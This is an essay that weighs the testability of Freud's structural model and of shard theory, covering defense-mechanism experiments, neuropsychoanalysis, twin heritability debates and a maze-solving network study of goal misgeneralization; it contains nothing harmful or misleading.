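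Freud held that the traits of the "anal character" (neatness, stinginess and stubbornness) go together, and that they come from conflicts over toilet training. Fisher and Greenberg found that the traits do tend to go together. But a psychology textbook from Open Textbooks, citing their 1996 book, reports few reliable links between toilet training and adult personality. This counts against the distinctive part of Freud's claim, which was about the cause. Anyone who knows a lot of people might notice without a theory that tidy people are often careful with money.

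Drew Westen, a clinical psychologist, thinks Freud's critics attack a version of the theory that most clinicians have also given up. His *Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud* (1998) answers the critic Frederick Crews, who had written that there was nothing at all to be said for the Freudian system. Westen defends several general propositions, including that much of mental life is unconscious and that motives can operate side by side, conflict and end in a compromise. A lot of research supports these propositions, but the claim that the mind has three parts isn't among them, and Westen remarks that present-day analysts no longer write much about ids and egos. Pope and Turner could accept the proposition about conflicting motives as it stands, so evidence for it can't favor Freud's theory over theirs.

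### Hostility to gay men and reaction formation

The best-known experiment on a single defense concerns reaction formation. Some psychoanalysts hold that men who are hostile to gay men are often resisting their own attraction to men. *Is homophobia associated with homosexual arousal?* (Adams, Wright and Lohr, 1996) tested this with 64 men who reported only heterosexual experience and arousal, divided by questionnaire into 35 "homophobic" men and 29 others. Each man watched sexually explicit videos of a man and a woman, two women, and two men while a gauge measured changes in the circumference of his penis.

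Both groups responded to the first two kinds of video, but only the homophobic group showed a significant increase during the video of two men. In that group, 54 percent had what the researchers counted as a definite erection, compared with 24 percent of the others. Learning that a man had responded this strongly would therefore multiply the odds that he belonged to the homophobic group by 2.25 (0.54/0.24). The pattern was far from universal, since a fifth of the homophobic men didn't respond at all.

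This was a riskier prediction than most of Freud's own, because the gauge doesn't depend on an analyst's interpretation and the two groups might well have responded alike. But the result doesn't clearly support reaction formation. When the men rated their own arousal to the video of two men, the homophobic group's ratings were as low as the other group's. Adams and his colleagues concluded that such men are either unaware of their arousal or deny it. Reaction formation is an unconscious defense, so only men who were unaware of their arousal could have been using it, not men who knew of it and lied on the form.

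*Putting Freud to the Test*, the part of the paper reprinted by the television program FRONTLINE, also describes a rival explanation. David Barlow and his colleagues had found that anxiety can increase a man's erection. If a video of two men makes homophobic men anxious, the anxiety might produce the response without any attraction. Both explanations predict the result, so it hardly favors either one. An experimenter could separate them by showing the same video to men who aren't homophobic while making them anxious in some other way, such as by threatening a mild electric shock. If these men responded like the homophobic men, anxiety would be enough to produce the response.

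Later studies used other measures and had conflicting results. Boris Cheval and colleagues tracked heterosexual men's eye movements as they looked at photographs. Homophobic men looked longer at pictures of male couples, but only if an earlier reaction-time task had shown an impulsive tendency to approach such pictures. Brain Blogger's *New Evidence of Homophobes' Secret Attraction for Men* (2016) presents this as evidence of repressed desire in some men. The article adds that the study may have missed others because they are good at managing stress and masking their attraction. That suggestion could be used to explain away any negative result unless researchers measure the masking separately. The article does recommend recording stress and genital responses in future studies.

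Cara MacInnis and Gordon Hodson (2013), in *Is Homophobia Associated with an Implicit Same-Sex Attraction?*, used an indirect measure of attraction with both men and women and found no sign that homophobic people were more attracted to their own sex. In a study of pupil size that PsyPost reports, men's pupils widened most for heterosexual pictures, and they widened less in homophobic men than in the others. The researchers suggested that homophobia may reflect discomfort with sexuality in general. A Freudian could easily accept this by saying that these men repress all their sexual wishes, not only the homosexual ones. But if both stronger and weaker responses to sexual pictures support Freud, the test that Adams and his colleagues devised could not count against him.

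### Seven defenses and sublimation

In *Freudian Defense Mechanisms and Empirical Findings in Modern Social Psychology* (1998), Roy Baumeister, Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer looked for evidence of seven defenses in experiments that mostly had other purposes. They found ample evidence for reaction formation, denial and isolation (keeping a threatening thought apart from other thoughts and feelings). They found little for displacement (redirecting an impulse from one target to another) and none for sublimation.

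A 1973 experiment by Donald Dutton and Robert Lake bears on reaction formation. They studied white students who considered themselves unprejudiced, and showed some of them false readings of their own bodily responses, suggesting they had reacted to pictures in a racist way. On the way out, each student met a beggar. The students who had seen the false readings gave more to a Black beggar than the other students did, but not to a white one.

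The behavior fits reaction formation, but Dutton and Lake had made up the racist impulse. A reason to think badly of themselves was enough to produce the effect in the students, without a hidden wish. Baumeister and his colleagues therefore describe defenses as ways of protecting self-esteem, whereas Freud thought that people defend themselves against an impulse.

Their explanation of projection differs from Freud's in a similar way. They accept that people sometimes see their own faults in others, but suggest that this may be a by-product of trying not to think about the fault. A person who keeps pushing away the thought that he is dishonest has dishonesty constantly on his mind, so he notices it readily in a colleague. Seeing it there needn't make him feel any better, as it should on Freud's account, where projection is supposed to relieve him of the fault.

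Sublimation received more support some years later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Theology, Taboos, and Creative Thinking* describes experiments in which Dov Cohen and colleagues asked people to make things such as sculptures, poems and cartoon captions. Protestants did more creative work after the experimenters aroused sexual feelings that the participants considered unacceptable, or made them suppress their anger. Anger alone didn't have this effect, and Catholics and Jews showed no such effect. In two surveys, Protestants who were more anxious about forbidden feelings also had more creative achievements.

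The results with suppressed anger are close to what Freud described, but they support a narrower claim than his because he never limited sublimation to one religion. If other laboratories replicate the results, Baumeister's conclusion that there is no evidence for sublimation will need revising. Replication still would not add support for Freud's division of the mind into id, ego and superego.

### Tests of the id, ego and superego

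Predicting that a homophobic man will respond to the video requires assuming that he is attracted to men, can't accept it, and has become hostile as a result. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the attraction comes from an id, a superego condemns it, or an ego carries out the defense. Someone who thinks the mind has two parts, or ten, could make the same prediction with the same confidence. The result is therefore equally likely under each of these models, so it doesn't support the structural model over the others.

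Researchers have come closest to testing the structural model itself in studies of conscience. Freud thought that a boy's fear of his father leads him to identify with his father, and that this identification forms the superego. Fisher and Greenberg concluded that boys identify more with fathers who are warm and friendly than with fathers who frighten them. That counts against Freud's account of how the superego forms, but not against its existence.

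Freud also thought that small children have no conscience of their own. In *Guilt in Young Children* (2002), Grazyna Kochanska and colleagues gave toddlers objects rigged to fall apart and told them the objects were special to the experimenters. Even at 22 months, well before the Oedipus complex is supposed to end, children looked away, squirmed and showed distress. Children whose mothers relied more on force and threats tended to show less guilt, which one wouldn't expect if a strict upbringing produced a strict superego.

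Freud would probably have said that the toddlers felt only fear of losing an adult's love, not guilt. The experiment can't rule this out, because the adult was in the room. A better test would be to film children who break something when they are alone.

Baumeister also tried to make the ego's energy measurable. He proposed that self-control uses up a limited supply, and called the loss "ego depletion" in reference to Freud. In his best-known experiment, also from 1998, he and his colleagues put hungry students in a room with fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Students who were allowed only radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten cookies kept going for about 19.

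In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people with a different pair of tasks and found almost no effect. Baumeister replied that the first task hadn't depleted anyone. He may have been right, since the laboratories hadn't used the cookies and radishes. But nobody could measure the supply of energy directly. The only way to tell whether the first task had used it up was to see whether people did worse on the second, which was the effect the laboratories were testing for.

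### Freud's neurons

Freud trained as a neurologist, and at first he tried to derive mental conflict from the behavior of nerve cells. In his *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, which he wrote in 1895 and never published, he starts from a principle he calls neuronal inertia. As *The Epistemological Foundations of Freud's Energetics Model* explains, neurons tend to get rid of any excitation that reaches them, ideally until none is left, according to this principle.

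Freud supposed that there were three kinds of neuron. The first receives excitation from the outside world, the second receives it from inside the body and stores memories, and the third produces conscious sensations. He described the ego as a group of neurons of the second kind that always holds some excitation in reserve.

Suppose a baby is hungry and someone feeds her. The excitation from hunger drains away, and the connection between the hunger and her memory of the breast becomes easier to pass through. The next time she is hungry, excitation runs along this connection and revives the memory so strongly that she hallucinates a breast, which doesn't feed her. The ego prevents this by diverting some of the excitation into its own neurons. The memory stays faint, and she can wait until her senses report a real breast. Freud later assigned this conflict between wish and delay to the id and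 the ego. The account is also quite close to shard theory's example of the baby with the juice pouch, because in both, satisfaction strengthens whatever path led to it.

Freud soon gave up this classification of neurons. He had assigned neurons to the three kinds according to what his psychology required them to do, and an anatomist couldn't have told the kinds apart under a microscope. No one could measure the excitation either. By 1915 Freud was writing that his divisions of the mind had, for the present, nothing to do with anatomy.

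According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history published in 2025, doctors and researchers in the 1930s again tied Freud's model to anatomy, placing the id in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, and the ego and superego in the cortex. In the early 1950s, some psychoanalysts took part in operations in which surgeons electrically stimulated patients' brains, hoping to find repressed memories and defenses. The collaboration didn't last long.

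### The ego as a brain network

The most detailed recent attempt connects the ego with the default-mode network, a group of brain regions that are most active when people lie idle in a scanner and become less active when they concentrate on a task. Carhart-Harris, Mayberg and colleagues (2008) suggested the connection in *Mourning and melancholia revisited* and called it preliminary. Robin Carhart-Harris and the neuroscientist Karl Friston (2010) developed it at length in *The default-mode, ego-functions and free-energy*, arguing that the network restrains activity in brain regions concerned with emotion and memory, much as Freud's ego restrains the id.

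"The default-mode, ego-functions and free-energy" (2010) compares Freud's ego to the brain's default mode network, citing several similarities. Two main parts of the network aren't yet connected in infants and become connected as children grow up, the same years in which Freud's ego develops. Damage to the front part of the network can leave people unable to control their impulses, a function Freud assigned to the ego. In dreams, psychosis, some epileptic attacks and hallucinogenic drug states, thinking becomes more like what Freud attributed to the id, and electrodes deep in the brain have recorded similar bursts of activity in all four.

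Carhart-Harris and Friston already knew these findings when they matched them with Freud, so there was little risk of a mismatch. They also had many passages to choose from, since they cite nearly five hundred numbered quotations. A network that strengthens during childhood could just as well correspond to language, patience or the ability to keep a secret. Their list of points of contact between Freud and neurobiology doesn't mention the superego.

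Another similarity is that Freud and Friston both use the term "free energy". In Freud's theory, the ego is supposed to bind it. Friston holds that the brain constantly predicts its input and tries to keep free energy low. His free energy is an upper limit on surprise, and the surprise of an event with probability p is −ln(p). An event that the brain gives a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Friston's version has the advantage that researchers can calculate it once they have written down what the brain expects.

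But calculating surprise doesn't measure what Freud was talking about, because the two quantities needn't rise and fall together. A man who feels the same forbidden desire at the same hour every day can predict it, so it surprises him very little, though on Freud's account it may press on him as hard as ever. He is much more surprised when a plate slips off a shelf in the next room, which needn't involve any wish.

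Carhart-Harris and Friston do suggest new tests, in which researchers would scan people in dreaming sleep or on hallucinogens to see whether bursts of activity from the emotional regions reach parts of the cortex they normally can't reach. These predictions could fail, but a neuroscientist who had never read Freud could make them too. The two men nearly concede this when they write that "Phenomenology and neurobiology can stand alone", and that the Freudian framework may dissolve once scientists fully understand these states.

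Carhart-Harris later scanned volunteers who had taken LSD. His team reported in 2016 that the people whose sense of self faded most also showed the largest drop in communication between two regions associated with the network. The questionnaire and the scanner are separate measurements, so the study could have found no correlation between them. The researchers called the experience "ego dissolution", but the volunteers lost the feeling of being a self, and Freud's ego also carries out repression, which people don't feel.

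### Solms's conscious id

Mark Solms, a psychoanalyst and neuropsychologist, has tried to correct Freud as well as confirm him. He argues that feelings are conscious by nature and arise in the upper brainstem, which is older than the cortex and can work without it. Because he identifies these feelings with the id, he concludes that the id is conscious, whereas Freud had said it was unconscious. *Entropy, Free Energy, and Symbolization* describes Solms's view that the cortex's role is to make images stable enough to think with.

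Solms deserves credit for letting evidence overturn something Freud said. Yet "the id" was Freud's new name for the unconscious, and Solms uses it for something conscious. Researchers in the 1930s put the id in the hypothalamus, Carhart-Harris and Friston connect it with regions for emotion and memory, and Solms puts it in the brainstem. Each proposal might be testable by itself. But if the id can be in any of these places, and can be conscious or not, then learning how one of these regions works won't show whether the id exists.

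Solms's work on dreams is a better example of a test. Many scientists had thought that the brainstem produces dreams more or less at random during REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur. Solms found patients who had stopped dreaming after damage deep in the frontal lobes, though their REM sleep continued. The damaged connections belong to a system involved in motivation. A scan shows where the damage is, and the patient reports whether she dreams, so neither measurement depends on the other. The finding is some evidence that motivation contributes to dreaming, as Freud thought, but it doesn't show that dreams disguise forbidden wishes.

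Recent publications mostly continue to match Freud's concepts with brain systems. *Integrating neuropsychoanalytic and neuropsychiatric perspectives into psychiatric clinical neuroscience curricula*, an overview from January 2026, discusses possible links between Freud's models and memory systems, and recommends including such ideas in psychiatrists' training. Giovagnoli, Patrikelis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain, Cognition, and Psychoanalysis*, reviewed studies of thinking and brain connectivity after psychoanalytic therapy. Such studies can show that treatment changes the brain, but this is weak evidence for Freud's model, since learning the piano also changes the brain and a therapist who rejected the id might produce the same changes.

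### Measuring the parts separately

Mechanistic language makes a theory testable only if someone can measure the parts of the mechanism independently of the behavior they are supposed to explain. Suppose a researcher says that a man ate a cake because his default-mode network failed to restrain him. If she never scanned him, she has only restated that he ate the cake. She could test her explanation by scanning fifty dieters in the morning, writing down who she expects to give in based on the scans, and leaving each of them alone with a cake in the afternoon, since her predictions could turn out to be wrong.

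Even if she were right, she would have tested only a claim about one brain network and self-control. To test the ego, she would need a prediction that follows from Freud's division of the mind but not from other divisions. If the ego's jobs belong to one part of the mind and conscience to another, we might expect injuries to affect the ego's jobs together and leave conscience intact, or the reverse.

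Damage to the lower front part of the brain, however, can ruin a person's control over impulses but leave perception, memory and movement intact. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered such damage before they were sixteen months old. Both were of normal intelligence, behaved irresponsibly and showed little guilt. Their injuries had impaired one of the ego's functions and much of what Freud assigned to the superego, but spared the rest of the ego. Two patients can't settle the matter, and Freud could defend the structural model by saying that he never drew sharp borders or promised that each part would have its own place in the brain, but he would then have to give up the prediction.

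The difficulty remains with simulated networks. *Neural network modeling of psychoanalytic concepts* (July 2025) discusses a healthy ego and a punitive superego in terms of such networks. It acknowledges that the literature contains many conceptions of the "ego ideal" and adopts one that suits its purpose. A programmer can read every number in such a model, but if he decided in advance which component to call the superego, he learns nothing about people by finding it there.

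Researchers could look for shards more fairly in a trained network that nobody built to contain them. They would still have to identify a shard independently of the behavior they want it to explain, for example by finding certain numbers inside the network and predicting the effect of changing them.

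## Human heredity and brain development as tests of shard theory

Turner said that shard theory would fail if the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning, and would explain little if evolution had built specialized modules for most of what people value. Some evidence on the first point comes from the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. The neurons fired when the juice was unexpected. Once a signal regularly preceded the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and they briefly went quiet if the juice failed to arrive. The neurons seem to register the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use this difference to set how much to strengthen an action.

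Neuroscientists still disagree about exactly what dopamine does, but few doubt that brains do reinforcement learning in some form. This is consistent with shard theory but also with its rivals, so shard theory's claim about genes is a more important test.

### Finding a concept in a brain

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner compares the genome to engineers who want an AI system to value trees. They might have the system maximize the number of trees it believes there are, using a program that reads this number from inside the network. But they have to write the program before training, when the network has no concept of a tree and nobody knows which circuits will represent one. The same problem applies to genes and a concept like death, which a child won't learn for years. By the same reasoning, Turner rules out inborn circuits that detect thoughts about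 cheating on a partner or about someone's higher status.

Genes can build circuits that respond to sensory input, because the nerves from the eye arrive in predictable places. Turner has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces that triggers reward. Genes could make nearly everyone care about babies in this way, but each person would have to learn to care about them.

An inborn circuit could find a learned concept if that concept ended up in much the same place in every brain. Turner argues against this possibility by pointing to people blind from birth, whose brains are organized very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about other people. A 2020 study by N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues weakens this argument. When people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces in a scanner, the faces activated the same region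 that responds to faces in sighted people. But that region contains many neurons, and an inborn circuit would still have to find the right ones.

Turner first estimated a chance of under 4 percent that evolution had produced a way around the problem. He raised the estimate to 8 percent after talking with Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a new technique for confining what a network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. This last change is a large concession about one of shard theory's three assumptions. Turner has said he would start to suspect other influences on people's values if that assumption were false.

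Readers suggested ways around the problem, such as imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby, which is nearly always its mother. It learns what she looks like, and later it follows only her. A crude inborn circuit has attached a motive to a learned concept. If the large thing moving nearby is a human, the chick may imprint on the human instead, as one would expect. Pope accepts all this and calls it a roundabout influence through the senses. Another reader complained that someone else might call the same influence direct. This makes the claim hard to test. If inborn detectors and learning together make nearly every adult capable of jealousy, an evolutionary psychologist can call the result a module and Turner can call it a shard, even though they agree about every step that produced it.

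### Miller's objection and the evidence from twins

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. He says genes don't need to scan an adult's brain to build a fear of death, just as they don't need to scan an adult's heart or hands to build those. One commenter replied that this confuses evolution with development. Evolution can favor people who avoid death, but Turner was asking how genes produce that avoidance in a growing child. Babies are born with some responses, such as the blink reflex, but not with a desire for dollar bills.

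Miller's main evidence is that people's values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences, not the share of the trait that genes produce. As Steven Byrnes explains in *Heritability*, genes give people two arms, but the number of arms has low heritability because most of the variation comes from accidents. Divorce is heritable, though nobody thinks there is a gene for it. Fuentes and Bird (2022) call heritability a correlation and deny that it measures nature against nurture.

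Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Let A be the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes, and C the share that comes from growing up in the same family. If the effects of genes simply add up, and both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, the correlation should be A + C for identical twins and A/2 + C for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives A.

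In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were. The correlation was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins, so

A = 2 × (0.62 − 0.42) = 0.40 and C = 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22.

The remaining 0.38 comes from whatever makes twins in the same family differ, including measurement error. In their own, fuller analysis, the researchers attributed 44 percent of the variation to genes and 18 percent to family. Genes accounted for only 12 percent of the variation in how religious the men recalled being while growing up, and family accounted for 56 percent.

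The figures for other values are similar. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40 percent. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2014) combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and found genetic influence on nearly every measure of political ideology. Deborah Betsworth and colleagues (1994) attributed 36 percent of the variation in vocational interests to genes and 9 percent to family environment.

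These estimates depend on the assumptions behind the formula. Byrnes points out that fraternal twins share half their genes but only about a quarter of their pairs of genes, which matters if genes work in combination. If pairs of genes explain 40 percent of the variation in a trait and family makes no difference, the correlations will be 0.40 for identical twins and 0.10 for fraternal twins, and the formula will give 0.60 for A and an impossible −0.20 for C. Estimates from DNA are often much lower than those from twins, especially for personality. Miller conceded that there were no very good studies yet of the DNA behind political, religious and moral ideology, and when Hatemi's team searched for individual genetic variants, none passed the usual statistical threshold. Nearly all twin studies compare people within one culture, so they can't detect what the culture does to everyone in it.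 But few critics of twin studies would say that genes have no influence on what people value, and Miller's objection depends on little more than genes having some influence.

### Heritable without being built in

Pope was surprised that anyone took shard theory for a blank-slate view. He guessed that genes explain roughly half the variation in a given trait, including values, and he expected reward circuits to differ from person to person for genetic reasons. He cited the domestication of foxes as evidence, because he thought breeders couldn't have achieved it if all foxes had the same inborn reward circuits.

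Byrnes explains the idea with an imaginary species of chess-playing programs that inherit different reward functions but are otherwise identical. Suppose one of them gets reward for keeping its queen as well as for winning. It and its identical twin will probably both learn to play cautiously, although neither inherited any moves. Someone who studied the species with Koenig's method would find that caution is heritable.

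Miller thought that if shard theory were true, heritability should fall with age, as experience accumulates. He reports that the heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. The heritability of religiousness also rose with age in Koenig's study. Pope answered that shard theory implies a rise, because an untrained network acts at random whatever its reward function is, and the reward function influences its behavior more as training goes on. Byrnes gives the example of a girl with an inborn readiness to like authoritarian ideas, who can't become an authoritarian until she hears of them. A rise does follow from the theory, but Pope said so only after Miller had described the pattern. Miller can also explain the rise, since he thinks many inherited tendencies appear only when a person reaches puberty, becomes a parent or is old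 enough to vote.

They had a similar exchange about brain development. Miller cited imaging studies showing that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex, though Pope and Turner had described that wiring as mostly random at the start. Pope replied that random wiring can still follow inherited statistics, just as engineers start neural networks from random numbers but choose how widely those numbers spread. Turner added that genes may affect which nerve fibers get insulation without encoding a circuit for recognizing dogs.

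Pope also argued that genes can't list the brain's connections one by one, because the genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Turner, his co-author, questioned this reasoning because a short program can produce a great deal of structure. A circuit for fearing death would also need only a tiny fraction of the brain's connections, and genes might have room for that.

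### Clarification or rescue?

This reply doesn't look like an ad hoc rescue, because Pope and Turner don't seem to have changed their position. They had built on an earlier essay in which Byrnes warned that a brain can learn from scratch without being a blank slate. When a reader raised twin studies under the original post, Turner had answered that mathematical ability is probably heritable, though evolution is unlikely to have written mathematics into the genome, and suggested that genes adjust how well the relevant parts of the brain learn. Pope and Turner were right to say that Miller had misread them.

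Most findings about heritability can't test shard theory, because Pope clarified that the theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. If 20, 40 and 60 percent would all have been consistent with the theory, finding 40 percent doesn't support it.

A heritability of 40 percent for political values doesn't favor built-in modules over shards. Evolutionary psychologists usually propose modules that everyone has, such as a fear of heights, and when everyone holds a value equally, there is no variation for genes to explain. Such a value could be entirely inborn and still have a heritability near zero, as the number of arms does.

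A better test would examine how genes influence a value. If they work through reward and learning, genes that make someone a conservative should mostly also affect simpler reactions, such as how much she enjoys novelty or how strongly a sudden noise upsets her. Researchers could measure those reactions in childhood and see how much of the heritability of conservatism they account for. If they left much of it unexplained, that would suggest that genes influence political values more specifically. But nobody has published a list of the reward circuits that shard theory allows, so a shard theorist could always attribute the unexplained part to a circuit the researchers didn't measure. Shard theorists have the same freedom in the juice example, where they can add a shard for every combination of cues, and the remedy is again to commit to a list beforehand.

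Turner came close to describing a test in the discussion below Miller's essay. He imagined adult frogs that have learned that a certain undercurrent is deadly, though no sight or smell gives it away. If genes can't access learned concepts, evolution can't make frogs fear that undercurrent as such. If biologists found young frogs that avoided it as soon as they understood what it was, with no sensory cue, bodily signal or past reward to explain this, that would be strong evidence against Turner's view. Turner used the example to argue that evolution might fail in such cases without our noticing, because we see only the adaptations that succeeded. That is a fair reply to Miller, who had cited the success of animals' adaptations as evidence against Turner, but it also means that ordinary observation of animals doesn't support Turner's view.

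Some psychologists held that evolution prepared people to learn to fear snakes or spiders faster than flowers, and to lose that fear more slowly. Experiments have tested this theory directly, and a review quoted on the page of Byrnes's essay reports that faster learning has rarely appeared. Most studies also found no difference in how quickly the fear faded, and most of those that found one came from a single laboratory. This counts against a specialized fear-learning module. It supports shard theory only a little, because people may still have inborn tendencies to notice snakes, which Turner's argument allows.

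### Byrnes's steering circuits

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with no knowledge of the world, and a Steering Subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes largely build. The Steering Subsystem can't interpret learned concepts. Instead, genes specify certain signals, such as a sweet taste or a rise in stress hormones, and parts of the Learning Subsystem learn to predict them. When a woman thinks of walking to the bakery, these predictors forecast sweetness, and the Steering Subsystem responds by making the thought more attractive. So inborn circuits can influence her plans without containing any information about bakeries.

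One commenter called shard theory mostly a "sexy name" for this picture. Turner agreed that shard theory owes Byrnes an enormous amount and knew of no neuroscience on which he and Byrnes disagreed. But the two accounts differ in emphasis. Pope and Turner call the inborn reward circuitry crude, whereas Byrnes thinks that describing it might take thousands of lines of code, and that describing an adult's desires might take millions or billions. In shard theory's juice example, the juice-shard bids for plans and reward only strengthens it afterwards, while in Byrnes's model inborn circuits keep evaluating plans throughout life.

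This difference can be tested by changing an animal's bodily needs so that something it has only ever disliked becomes useful. If values come from past reward, the animal should want the thing only after experiencing its benefit, but if inborn circuits judge predicted tastes, it might want it at once. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published such an experiment on rats in 2013. Whenever a certain lever appeared, the rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt while short of it.

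Byrnes's model explains this result easily. The result fits poorly with the claim that every shard requires past reward, because the lever had never led to anything the rats liked. A shard theorist could point out that ordinary rat food contains some salt, so the rats might already have had a weak salt-shard. Researchers could test this by raising rats on food whose salt they can't taste. The theorist could also adopt Byrnes's account, which Turner's argument about genes permits because taste is a sense. But then shard theory would no longer rule out values that form without past reward, and it rules out little else.

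We would learn little about AI systems from any of these results. A neural network has no genome, and engineers usually start it from random numbers, so the assumption that Miller disputes about brains is true of many networks by design. If he were right about people, Pope and Turner would have less reason to expect AI systems to acquire values as people do, but a network trained by reinforcement learning might still contain shards.

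## Interventions on a maze-solving network

In March 2023, Turner and a small team published the results of their search for shards in a neural network that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. Other researchers had designed the task and trained the network. Turner's team watched the mouse in thousands of new mazes and changed numbers inside the network to see how this affected the mouse's behavior.

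### The network

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the task to a 2019 suggestion by the researcher Evan Hubinger. If the goal is always in the same part of the maze during training, a network may learn to go there instead of to the goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues built such a task and trained 15 networks on it. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese brings a reward of 10 and ends the game. During training, the cheese appeared only within a square region in the top-right corner, which ranged from one square wide for the first network to 15 for the last. Turner's team mainly studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares.

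This network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. It is a policy network, so it takes in what an agent observes, here a small picture of the whole maze, and gives a probability for each action. The mouse can move in four directions or stay put. The network has no memory, so it computes each step from the current picture alone. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and had no loops, so only one direct path connected any two squares. Training continued until the mouse reached the cheese nearly every time.

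When the cheese was outside the top right, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it by on the way to the top right. In one maze, it headed for the top right when it was only three squares north of the cheese. This is goal misgeneralization, since the mouse still navigated the maze competently.

Before he saw any of this behavior, Turner predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and search for cheese more strongly once there. He was largely right. But Hubinger had proposed the task as a way to produce this kind of conflict, so people could have expected it without shard theory.

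### Predictions on record

Turner also invited other people to predict what his team had found. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, written as TurnTrout, he explained that each team member had written down predictions during the project so they couldn't later convince themselves they had known the answers. He listed questions for readers to answer publicly and promised to share the results even if they were unimpressive or didn't confirm his hunches.

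In one set of questions, readers divided 100 percent among three possibilities for the network's goals: a "single mesa objective" (one goal, acquired in training) that the network plans to achieve, "several contextually activated goals", or something weirder than either. The answers for a single goal ranged from 0.5 to 80 percent. The reader who gave it 80 percent put 15 percent on several goals, while another reader put 60 percent on several goals. If the network clearly turned out to have several goals, the second reader would have given the correct answer four times the probability that the first did.

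Another question began "We will conclude that the policy contains at least two sub-policies", one roughly for cheese and one for the top-right corner. Five readers gave this between 60 and 85 percent. A sixth entered "conclude what you want" instead of a number. That is a fair complaint, since readers had to predict partly how the team would interpret its results.

Other questions had measurable answers. One was whether the team could edit the network so that the mouse got the cheese at least 90 percent less often but still reached the corner nearly as often as before. Three readers put the probability at 70, 66 and 50 percent.

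One reader welcomed the exercise but warned that someone who records only a prediction can explain away a failure and keep whichever assumption they are most attached to. The reader suggested also writing down what to expect if a particular assumption holds and if it doesn't. Turner promised a later post with the team's answers. The results published in March include some of the team's predictions and an admission that Turner forgot to record one before an experiment that worked.

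### Four distances

In some mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two it is heading for. In others, the path forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The team called this fork the decision square and tried to predict from the maze's layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

The researchers used logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to get the log-odds of an outcome, as in the additive version of the juice example. They fitted the weights on 8,000 mazes and checked them on another 2,000. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1 percent of the mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on four distances was right 83.3 percent of the time, almost halving the errors. No method could be right every time, because the network only gives probabilities,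 so the mouse may act differently in the same maze.

The third column below shows how increasing each distance by one unit on the regression's scale would change a 69.1 percent chance of reaching the cheese.

| Distance | Coefficient | New chance of cheese | Verdict of the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.623 | 55% | Probably real, low confidence |
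| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | 43% | Real |
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −2.786 | 12% | Real |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 region, in a straight line | +1.326 | 89% | Statistical artifact |

Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing the straight-line distance to the cheese. An agent that wants cheese as soon as possible should care only how many steps away it is, not how close it looks in the picture when a wall blocks the direct route. But according to shard theory, a shard activates most strongly in situations like those in which the agent was rewarded, and in training the mouse's rewarded moves toward cheese usually happened near the cheese. Turner therefore expected straight-line distance to matter even after the regression controlled for path length, and in this first analysis it did.

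The distance from the cheese to the top-right square had the largest effect. In one maze, the mouse detoured four squares for cheese fairly near the top right, but in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start. The team's explanation was that the cheese-shard is more active when the cheese is close to the top right, where it used to be.

The team expected the mouse to be more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was near the 5×5 region, because such situations are more like training. The regression showed the opposite, and they wrote that they were confused by it.

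### What the follow-up left standing

A reader named Dan Braun warned that regression weights can mislead, and even have the wrong sign, when the factors are closely related. The straight-line and path distances to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886, so the data provided little information for separating their effects.

The team responded with a longer analysis, for which Peli Grietzer did the statistics. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes, of which 5,239 had a suitable decision square. Always predicting "cheese" was right in 71.4 percent of these. They tried 11 distances one at a time, kept the six that predicted better than this, then looked for those whose weights kept the same sign when the distances were combined in different ways. Three did, and together they predicted 82.4 percent of outcomes correctly. The distance that had the wrong sign earlier wasn't among them. By itself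 it predicted slightly worse than always predicting "cheese", and the team dismissed its earlier weight as an artifact.

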